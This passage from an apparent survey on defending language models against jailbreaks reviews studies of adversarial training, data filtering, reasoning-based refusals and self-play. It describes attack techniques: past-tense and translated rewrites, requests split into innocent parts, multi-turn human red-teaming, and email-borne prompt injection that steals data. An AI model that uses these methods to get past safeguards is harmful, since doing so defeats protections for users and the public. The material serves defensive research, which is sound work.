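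They also combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests and scored each model on the worst 10% of its answers to each request. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But extra reasoning hardly helped when a second model could rewrite the harmful requests, and the second model usually needed only a few tries. It often succeeded by removing the harmful intent from the wording, leaving a request for information with legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues blame this on a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, because answering the rewritten request may not break the policy. More reasoning can help a model apply its policy, but it can't settle whether to answer a request when the policy leaves that open.

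Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them on the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

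Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the work for a skilled attacker, which is a real gain, but 23 attempts is still not many. The fall from 36% to 19% probably overstates the effect, because the prompts tried at level 1 had all worked against a model that reasoned more, while those tried at level 5 had all worked against one that reasoned less.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, perhaps because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

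Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as Qwen3 also become more robust when they reason for longer, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning is visible, as it is to anyone who runs an open model, more of it makes the model consistently less robust. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance that at least one step does is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even if the final answer is a refusal.

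Extra thinking also does not fully replace training on attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps more when the parts of an attacked prompt resemble the model's training data, and when the model is already fairly robust. Even light fine-tuning on attacked data increased the benefit. A developer who skips adversarial training may therefore gain less from extra thinking.

To get past a model that reasons about a policy, an attacker has to make the request look acceptable under the policy or disrupt the reasoning. Disguising the wording is not enough if the model can still identify the harmful request. The attacker can still split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, because each question may well be acceptable by itself.

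### Removing the knowledge

The methods above leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. If a developer removes the relevant material from the training data beforehand, a jailbreak can still get the model to answer, but the answer will be vague or wrong. Such a jailbreak isn't universal under Sharma and colleagues' definition, however reliably it gets the model to comply, because it yields no detailed harmful information.

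In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. For the main phase of training, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In one version, they then used a classifier to restore harmless documents for the final phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

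On questions about the removed topics, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, whereas an attacker can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breakers, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

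Filtering fails when the attacker supplies a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models used such passages as well as any other model. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, and the combination also resisted prompts full of worked examples better. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. This weakness is less serious because someone who already has the right passage needs the model less. On a closed service, the ability to use supplied passages can even be useful, since the provider could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

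O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on false information about the same topics. This didn't reliably help, and it often made the filtered models score higher on the test questions, possibly because they learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

The results come from small models and from a topic that depends on specialised facts. Filtering is unlikely to do much against harassment or fraud, which require little specialised knowledge. Hacking is also a difficult case because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

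In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports, from the reinforcement learning environments. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test on real software flaws. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

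Moonshot wanted only to avoid raising the limit of what open models can do, and by its own count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7%. The cuts also came late. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It therefore probably retains what K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, so the resistance to fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues found may not carry over.

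TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the earlier model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when government agencies tested it. If K3.1 Pro's refusals also offer little protection, an attacker has to make up for a fairly small loss of skill by fine-tuning the model, supplying the missing techniques or using DeepSeek's model instead.

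## Does training on known attacks stop attacks found later?

That depends on how the later attack differs from the ones used in training. Training on an attack usually stops the same attack on new requests. An attacker who searches again for jailbreak prompts on the retrained model will find fewer that work than before, but often still finds some. Training may do almost nothing against a different kind of attack, and people who adjust their approach as they go still often succeed.

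A "new" attack can therefore mean any of four things, and each is usually harder on the defence than the one before:

1. The same attack, applied to requests that weren't in the training data.
2. A fresh run of the same search, this time against the retrained model.
3. A different method of attack.
4. A person or program that adapts to the defence.

Researchers don't always say which of these they tested. Liu and colleagues' test of "unknown" jailbreaks, for example, changed only the requests.

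### The same attack on new requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many models will answer a harmful request if it is phrased in the past tense, like a question about history. They had an older model rewrite each request up to 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. They then tried to remove this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. The table shows the results, as percentages, on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

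| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The model clearly learned to refuse past-tense requests in general, not just the 50 it had trained on. But the training that stopped every attack in the test also made the model refuse about a fifth of harmless requests. With only 50 test requests, zero successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of several per cent. Raising the share of refusals in the training data above 5% only made the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve this trade-off.

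In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test. Their search fills a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. At each step, a model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another. A judge model then compares the answers to the new prompt and the prompt already in that cell, and the search keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer. After 2,000 steps against Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked.

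They ran this search 15 times, fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or one prompt in 300. Scores on a maths test and a knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, though neither test measures over-refusal.

### Running the same search again

Samvelyan and colleagues then started the search afresh against the fine-tuned model. After 2,000 steps, 39% of the prompts in the grid worked.

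So the same model failed on 0.3% of prompts in one test and 39% in the other, although both used the same search, kinds of harm and styles. The 300 prompts in the first test came from attacks on the old model, while the new run could find weaknesses that remained after fine-tuning. The first test is a static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of attack prompts. The second is an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker can respond to the defence. The conclusion changed even though rerunning an unchanged search is about the mildest form of adaptation.

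The drop from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between searching for attacks and fine-tuning would reduce the rate further, but they didn't test this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did repeat the process on their image classifier, but the later rounds brought no improvement.

R2D2 held up much better against a fresh run of GCG, which succeeded on only 5.5% of requests. One likely reason is that R2D2 keeps updating its attack prompts, while Samvelyan and colleagues computed all of theirs in advance. Training on precomputed attacks also gave much less protection in the *MixAT* experiments. But R2D2 and Rainbow Teaming use different models and very different searches, so we can't attribute the gap between 5.5% and 39% to the updating alone.

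When people do the searching, it makes sense to measure how long they take. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, did this before chatbots were in wide use. One model in their system wrote the next sentence of a story, and a small classifier blocked any sentence in which a character got hurt. The attackers had to write a passage with an injury that the classifier would miss. The researchers trained the classifier in three rounds:

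1. Contractors wrote such passages by hand.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the ones that had worked.
3. Contractors wrote more passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

Contractors then attacked the classifier again. With the tool, they needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13 with the original classifier. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The second comparison is fairly uncertain, as the 95% interval for the increase is 1.5 to 3.5 times.

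The remaining failures also seemed less serious. The worst one in a small sample from the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst one from the final classifier only hinted that someone's father had died. Training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones, since the passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often.

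Every version of the classifier did equally well on typical text. In a test of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, each version missed two or three of the passages with injuries. This test alone would not have shown that finding a failure took twice as long in the last version as in the first.

Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that their own researchers could find worse failures than the contractors had, partly because the two groups searched differently. The contractors' times therefore measure resistance to one group's way of searching.

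### A different kind of attack

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 against many attacks besides GCG. The table shows the percentage success rates of some of these attacks on Zephyr-7B and on the R2D2 model.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Gradient search over tokens (used in training) | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | Older gradient search over tokens | 60.5 | 5.5 |
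| Handwritten jailbreaks | People wrote them earlier | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten prompts | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP, copied from another model | As TAP, without access to the target | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| TAP | A second model tries many branching rewrites | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2's training against GCG also gave some protection against other attacks. Handwritten jailbreaks, which look nothing like GCG's strings of tokens, succeeded only about a fifth as often as on the undefended model. But R2D2 did very little against fluent rewrites that disguise the purpose of a request. TAP, which produces such rewrites, succeeded almost as often as it did on the undefended model. This can't be only because TAP adapts its rewrites to R2D2, since rewrites made against another model still worked more than half the time.

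Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several different attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues' results are consistent with that. They fine-tuned a model on natural-language prompts in ten styles, generated by Rainbow Teaming, and the success rate of PAIR, a different search method, fell from 14% to zero. However, the two methods have a lot in common, since both use a model to rewrite requests in ordinary language, and PAIR was already fairly weak against the target model before the fine-tuning.

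The past-tense attack is a much simpler test because it needs no search for clever wording. On the R2D2 model, it raised the success rate from 23% for direct requests to 98%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama-3 as the judge, the rate rose from 21% to 56%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison also favours the attack, which had 20 tries. But the extra tries explain only part of the increase, since on GPT-4o a single past-tense rewrite worked 57% of the time, compared with 1% for the direct request.

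Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the past-tense attack with GCG suffixes that other researchers had made for Vicuna. By the Llama-3 judge's scores, the suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore far more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to GCG, which had been public for about a year, but less resistant to the past-tense attack, which nobody had published.

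Training to refuse had left a similar gap for translated requests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and translated GPT-4's answers back into English. About 1% of the requests worked in English. 79% got a harmful answer in at least one of four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, compared with 11% for four widely used languages, including Arabic and Italian. GPT-4 could understand the requests in Zulu, but its training to refuse had not carried over to them. Its answers were often less detailed than those to a well-known handwritten jailbreak in English.

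These models are all outdated now, and developers have since trained models to reason about a safety policy before answering. The past-tense attack still worked on o1-preview despite this training, succeeding on 78% of requests according to the GPT-4 judge and 50% according to the Llama-3 judge. Many of the answers were general and not very useful to an attacker, so these figures probably overstate the harm.

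A more recent test used an attack that was found after the defences were developed. In 2025, Lüdke and colleagues introduced an attack based on a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. The attacker supplies the harmful answer, and the diffusion model fills in prompts that would naturally lead to it. Hu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3-8B with several older defences, using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

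| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Generated prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 |
| Continuous training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 |

The last column suggests that all four defences offer almost no protection against a capable attacker, although they look strong in the first two columns. Even MixAT, which trains on rewrites, perturbed embeddings and GCG prompts, failed on three-quarters of the requests. Hu and colleagues were proposing a rival defence that trains on generated prompts, so they had a reason to include the attack in the last column. Still, the choice of test alone can't easily explain success rates this high.

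The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 34 attack methods, of which 9 date from 2023, 17 from 2024 and 8 from 2025. A developer who had trained on every listed attack from 2023 would have faced 25 more within two years. But most of those 25 were variants of known ideas, since six of the survey's seven families already had at least one member in 2023. The only family to appear later consists of attacks that make small random edits to the text.

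Defenders could benefit if training on a few attacks from a family protected against the rest, but the results so far are mixed. R2D2 generalised well from GCG to AutoPrompt, which uses the same kind of search, but nobody has tested every family this way. Xu and colleagues also found far fewer published defences than attacks, and suggest this is partly because an attacker needs only one method that works.

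### Attackers who adapt

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack several defences through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes. The attackers could hold a long conversation but couldn't see the model's internals. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge both accepted it.

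Human attackers succeeded on 75.4% of requests to the latent adversarial training model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. Six automated attacks together succeeded on only 10.0%, even though two of them had access to the model's weights. On a model with circuit breakers, human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of requests and the automated attacks on 8.3%.

Li and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison between people and programs. The people had several turns and could vary the temperature, whereas the programs had only one turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn, so the conversation format may account for much of the difference. Developers had trained and tested these defences mostly on single messages.

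The study also has no figure for human attacks on the original Llama-3, so we can't tell from it how much protection the training added. One red-teamer found the latent training model harder to break than most, but another thought it was only slightly harder than the ordinary version and that the same tactics worked on both.

The attackers' comments show how they adapted. One attacker had relied on a trick against another defence, but it almost never worked on the latent training model, so the attacker found a different one that did. An automated attack with a fixed method would have stopped after the first trick failed.

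These people made a separate jailbreak for each request, so their 75% success rate across unrelated requests isn't evidence of a universal jailbreak. It does show that a patient person can often succeed even when automated attacks rarely do.

Google DeepMind has described how it tests and trains its Gemini models against adaptive attacks that use indirect prompt injection, a threat related to jailbreaks. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. The user is the victim, and the hidden instruction may look harmless, for example an order to forward a message. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still obey it, so results for one threat don't necessarily apply to the other.

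Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider an attacker who wants to steal private information. The attacker looks for the text x that maximises

E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]

Here u is the user's instruction, d is the private information, and M is the model's output when it reads u, d and x. A is 1 if that output sends d to the attacker and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the instructions and information the model might encounter. The attacker doesn't know u or d in advance, so x has to work for many users. This makes it a universal attack, and Shi and colleagues focus on such attacks because an attacker can make one with few resources and use it on many people at once.

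The attacker can't compute the true average either, so the practical solution is to tune x on invented users and secrets and hope that it generalises to real ones.

Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.0 in this way and used what they learned to train Gemini 2.5. They report that many defences did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed against slightly altered versions. Adversarial fine-tuning made the model harder to attack with no noticeable loss on other tasks, a better result than in most of the academic experiments. But they also write that it is clearly not enough on its own, because no developer can list every possible attack. This admission is more convincing because they were assessing their own company's product.

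In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Why the protection is incomplete

Hu and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the loss that training reduces with the loss that matters. Write ℓ for the inner maximum in the min-max objective, which is the worst loss an attacker can cause by perturbing a given prompt. The population robust risk, R_pop, is the average of ℓ over all the prompts and answers that occur in natural language. Nobody can compute this, so the trainer uses the empirical robust risk, R_emp, which is the average over a finite training set. The trainer can't compute that exactly either, because finding the true maximum is too hard. If R_found is the average loss under the attacks that the search actually finds, then

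R_pop − R_found = (R_pop − R_emp) + (R_emp − R_found)

The first bracket is the error from prompts missing from the training set, and the second is the error from failing to find the worst perturbations of the prompts in it. Suppose training ends with R_found at 0.05, R_emp at 0.15 and R_pop at 0.60. The training log then shows a loss of 0.05, but the loss on language as a whole is twelve times as high. A better search could reveal only 0.10 of the difference. The other 0.45 comes from prompts that aren't in the training set or close to anything in it.

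On this account, past-tense and translated requests are missing prompts. They are ordinary sentences that work on many models, and training sets happened to contain too few of them. A GCG suffix is more like a missed perturbation, because it exploits the details of one model and usually transfers less well to other models.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the two errors are largely separate. After continuous training on a standard set of requests, random variation had a success rate of zero, but generated prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. After training on generated prompts without perturbing them, the success rates were 88% for random variation and 23% for generated prompts. Several newer methods therefore try to widen the training set as well as strengthen the search.

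Widening the training set enough is difficult. Hu and colleagues point to the variety of language and to a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that learning to be robust takes more data than learning to do well on ordinary inputs. To see the effect of variety alone, suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to phrase a harmful request, and a developer collects 1,000 examples at random. Each phrasing has a chance of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of never being drawn, so the training set will miss about 370 of them. With 5,000 examples, it will miss about seven.

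Real models do better than this, because learning to refuse one phrasing helps them refuse similar ones. But real language has no fixed list of 1,000 phrasings, and an attacker needs to find only one that training didn't cover.

This last point also limits what we can learn from R_pop, because it is an average over natural prompts and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If a model always fails on a phrasing used in 1% of harmful prompts and never fails on the rest, its average failure rate is 1%, but anyone who discovers that phrasing has a universal jailbreak. Closing both gaps in the equation would help a great deal, but a low population risk wouldn't rule out a successful attack.

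Developers often use the same kind of search for training and testing, so a weak search can also make a model look more robust than it is. For example, GCG never broke R2D2 on HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests, but TAP broke it on 76.5% of them. Someone who had run only GCG might have concluded that no prompt could break R2D2. Even with many more steps, GCG couldn't make the harmful openings likely.

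Part of the reason may be that GCG searches only for prompts that make the response begin in one particular way, while TAP counts any harmful answer as a success. Schwinn and Geisler's improved attack showed that the robustness of circuit breakers had been similarly overestimated. An attack can fail because its search was too weak, even when the model has a weakness.

### Making attacks more expensive

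Training can be worthwhile even if it never makes successful attacks impossible. Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. In practice, a defence mostly makes attacks take more effort and resources, and the developer has to decide whether the increase is large enough to matter.

Training on known attacks is most useful against people who copy published jailbreaks, since they may not know how to find another when one stops working. GPT-4o's resistance to the old GCG suffixes shows that a newer model can resist a published attack almost completely. Developers don't always achieve this. FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

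The gains are smaller against people who look for their own attacks. Ziegler and colleagues trained on about 6,400 passages written by contractors, plus 12,500 paraphrases, which doubled the time needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26. That delay won't stop anyone who wants one harmful answer. But if every request needs its own attack, 100 requests take almost 22 hours longer, which might put off some attackers and gives the developer more time to notice the others.

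An attacker has to search for a universal attack only once, so that calculation doesn't apply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack needs only an older, cheap model to rewrite each question. To make universal attacks harder, training would have to make new techniques harder to discover, and none of these studies measured that difficulty directly.

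## How can training cover more of the attacks that might come?

Researchers have tried to make training cover more of the possible attacks by sampling many prompts from a generative model, recombining parts of known attacks, or training the defended model against an attacker that keeps learning.

### Sampling prompts that fit a harmful answer

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke et al., 2025) introduces an attack that uses a diffusion language model to fill in prompts that fit a given harmful answer. Each run can produce a different prompt, without a compute-intensive search for each one.

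Hu and colleagues turned this attack into a defence called distributional adversarial training, or DAT. It has four steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of an answer that complies.
2. For each opening, sample 1,000 prompts from LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model.
3. Give each prompt to the model that needs protection, grade the answer with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 prompts that score highest.
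4. Run continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a KL penalty.

The trainer minimises

E[ max over δ of ( log p(y | e(x) + δ) − log p(r | e(x) + δ) ) ] + λ · KL

where y is the harmful opening, r is a refusal, λ is the weight on the penalty, and the average runs over the openings and the prompts x sampled for them. The sampled prompts cover different phrasings, while the perturbation δ covers weaknesses close to each one.

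The table compares DAT with earlier defences on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. "Any attack" is the percentage of requests for which at least one of five attacks worked: GCG, PAIR, random variation, generated prompts, and asking the plain question 1,000 times. "Harmless" is the percentage of XSTest requests answered. Dashes mark combinations that Hu and colleagues didn't report.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B: generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless | Qwen2.5-14B: generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless |
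| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous training | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Latent training | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | – | – | – |
| Circuit breakers | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | – | – | – |
| MixAT with GCG | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama-3-8B, DAT answered exactly as many XSTest requests as continuous training did, so its extra robustness doesn't seem to come from refusing more often in general. On Qwen2.5-14B it did refuse more. (Circuit breakers had XSTest requests in their training data, which flatters their score.)

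The filter in step 3 matters a great deal, because adding text that works as an attack helps much more than just adding more text. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 best prompts for each request and another on the 16 worst, and matched the two for helpfulness. The model trained on the best prompts resisted the generated-prompt attack on 78% of requests, and the other on only 39%. Training on just one good prompt per request raised resistance to 46%, above the result for the 16 worst.

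Only some of these tests used kinds of attack that were absent from DAT's training. DAT does not train on GCG or PAIR, and both searched for new prompts against the trained model, succeeding on at most 8% of requests. But the generated-prompt attack, which produces the most striking gap in the table, uses the same sampling method as DAT's training set. DAT had therefore trained on this kind of attack, though with different requests, while the other defences had not. The attack still succeeded on about a third of requests to Llama-3-8B. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with past-tense and translated requests, but their main tests include neither.

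### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on all natural ones, if the generator is good enough. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_diff the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

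where ε is the average total variation distance between the natural prompts for a harmful answer and the generated ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts.

Suppose 70% of natural prompts for some answer are direct requests, 20% are stories and 10% are in the past tense, while the diffusion model produces 80% direct requests, 20% stories and nothing in the past tense. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. With M at 5, the two average losses can differ by up to 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1. They differ by 1 if the loss is 5 on past-tense prompts and −5 on direct ones.

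Nobody can check that ε is small, because that would require knowing how often every possible prompt occurs in natural language, which is what the diffusion model is supposed to estimate. Comparing samples doesn't solve the problem. If two generators each choose evenly from a trillion prompts, a thousand prompts from each will almost certainly contain no repeats, whether the generators are identical (distance 0) or have no prompts in common (distance 1, the maximum). A program that can tell natural prompts from generated ones would prove that ε is large, but failing to build one doesn't prove that it's small.

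The training procedure also departs from the theorem, whose bound applies to the diffusion model's whole output for all harmful answers. DAT instead keeps 1.6% of the samples for 100 openings. That selection clearly improves the results, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so the experiments are much better evidence for DAT than the bound is.

### Why some attacks transfer to other models

One reason to train on natural prompts is that they tend to work on many models. Hu and colleagues made attacks against Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, including two defended versions of Llama. The generated prompts transferred much more often than GCG suffixes or random variations. Hu and colleagues call these prompts data-specific, because they exploit patterns in language that most models learn from similar data, and call attacks such as GCG model-specific.

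Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why attacks on a model's internal values transfer even less. Suppose network A represents a prompt as (2, 5) and computes its output with weights (1, 0), giving 2. Network B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (5, 2), and uses weights (0, 1), which also gives 2. The two networks give the same output for every prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt that A represents as (3, 5), B represents it as (5, 3), and both outputs rise to 3. But if the attacker adds (1, 0) to both networks' internal values, A's output rises to 3 while B's stays at 2.

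Real networks can differ by much more than the order of two numbers. If B's internal values are a random rotation of A's in H dimensions, the best small perturbation for A has an effect on B that is, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) as large as its effect on A, or about 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions. Half the time, it also pushes B in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the pattern on language models. They tuned 80 embeddings to jailbreak one model, then added them to prompts for other models with embeddings of the same length. The attack rarely affected a second model unless the two had closely aligned representations. Text attacks don't always transfer either. When they tuned a GCG suffix on two models that handle images and text, its success rate on 14 similar models ranged from zero to 100%, and tended to be higher on models built from the same language model.

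*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transferred between all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. A jailbreak's strength on the first model and the similarity of the two models' representations both predicted whether it would work on the second. Transfer was always considerable between very similar models, and strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar ones.

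Perturbations computed on another model are therefore nearly useless for training. Each model needs its own, which continuous training can produce with little compute. Prompts that transfer are worth storing and reusing on later models. They are also more urgent to cover, because an attacker can develop them on an open model without sending the closed one any suspicious queries. DAT's filter tests prompts only on the model being trained, so a developer who wants prompts that transfer could test them on several models instead.

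Transfer doesn't fully explain DAT's advantage. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed against generated prompts because it trains on model-specific attacks. But MixAT also trains on persuasive rewrites in ordinary language, which should be closer to the natural prompts DAT uses.

### Recombining parts of known attacks

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, propose that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of old skills, such as adopting a persona or splitting a request into parts. If they are right, a developer can cover the skills the next attack will use, and enough ways of combining them, without having to predict the attack itself.

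They examined 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills from each attack and compressed them into a sparse dictionary, a set of basic skills of which any one attack needs only a few. Language models then wrote a readable description of each skill. In standard sparse dictionary learning, each item is a vector a, and the algorithm looks for a matrix D, whose columns are the basic parts, and weights z that minimise

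‖a − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

added up over all the items. The left-hand term penalises a poor fit. The other, the sum of the absolute weights, favours using few parts.

Suppose the dictionary contains a persona skill at (1, 0, 0) and a translation skill at (0, 1, 0). A new attack at (0.9, 0.8, 0) is a mixture of the two, even if it looks new. No mixture of them comes close to an attack at (0, 0, 1), because it uses something the dictionary doesn't contain.

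Dabas and colleagues found that small combinations of earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and explained them better as the dictionary grew. The improvement with size is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Under a formula like the one above, adding columns to the dictionary can never make the best fit worse, so a larger dictionary would explain unrelated text better too. The number of skills needed to explain a new attack is more informative.

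Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, trains models on many different combinations of skills instead of copies of published attacks. Fifty skills would give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Dabas and colleagues report that this made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including ones that take several turns, with little over-refusal. Covering more skills mattered more than adding more data, which is similar to what Hu and colleagues found about sample quality.

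An attack published after the training data was collected is a fairer test than one held back at random, because variants of the same idea often appear close together. But even a later attack wasn't designed to beat this defence. If most new attacks reuse old skills, stopping them is also weak evidence that the defence would stop the rare attack that introduces a new one. Someone who knows how the defence works would look for that kind of attack. The past-tense attack may have introduced a new skill when it appeared.

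*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models an attacker who combines skills to hide a harmful intent, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages over the defender. Training against all the known skills therefore may not be enough to stop the attacker, even if no new ones appear.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Samples and dictionaries give the trainer a fixed set of attacks. In self-play, an attacker model and a defender model train against each other by reinforcement learning, so the attacks change as the defence improves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the result as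 the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

A safety classifier determines the rewards. The defender gains a set amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful prompt or giving a helpful answer to a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless prompt, and −2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's score, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the original request. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from maximising its reward by refusing everything.

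Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe on average. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero. If the defender's average score on some prompt were negative, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

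An average can hide failures, since a defender that scores +1 on 99 answers to a prompt and −1 on the hundredth still averages 0.98. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gets a guarantee for every answer by using a stricter equilibrium, but this requires the defender to already respond as well as possible to every prompt, which is close to assuming the result. Neither proof shows that training reaches the equilibrium, and in both, an answer is safe if the reward model scores it as safe.

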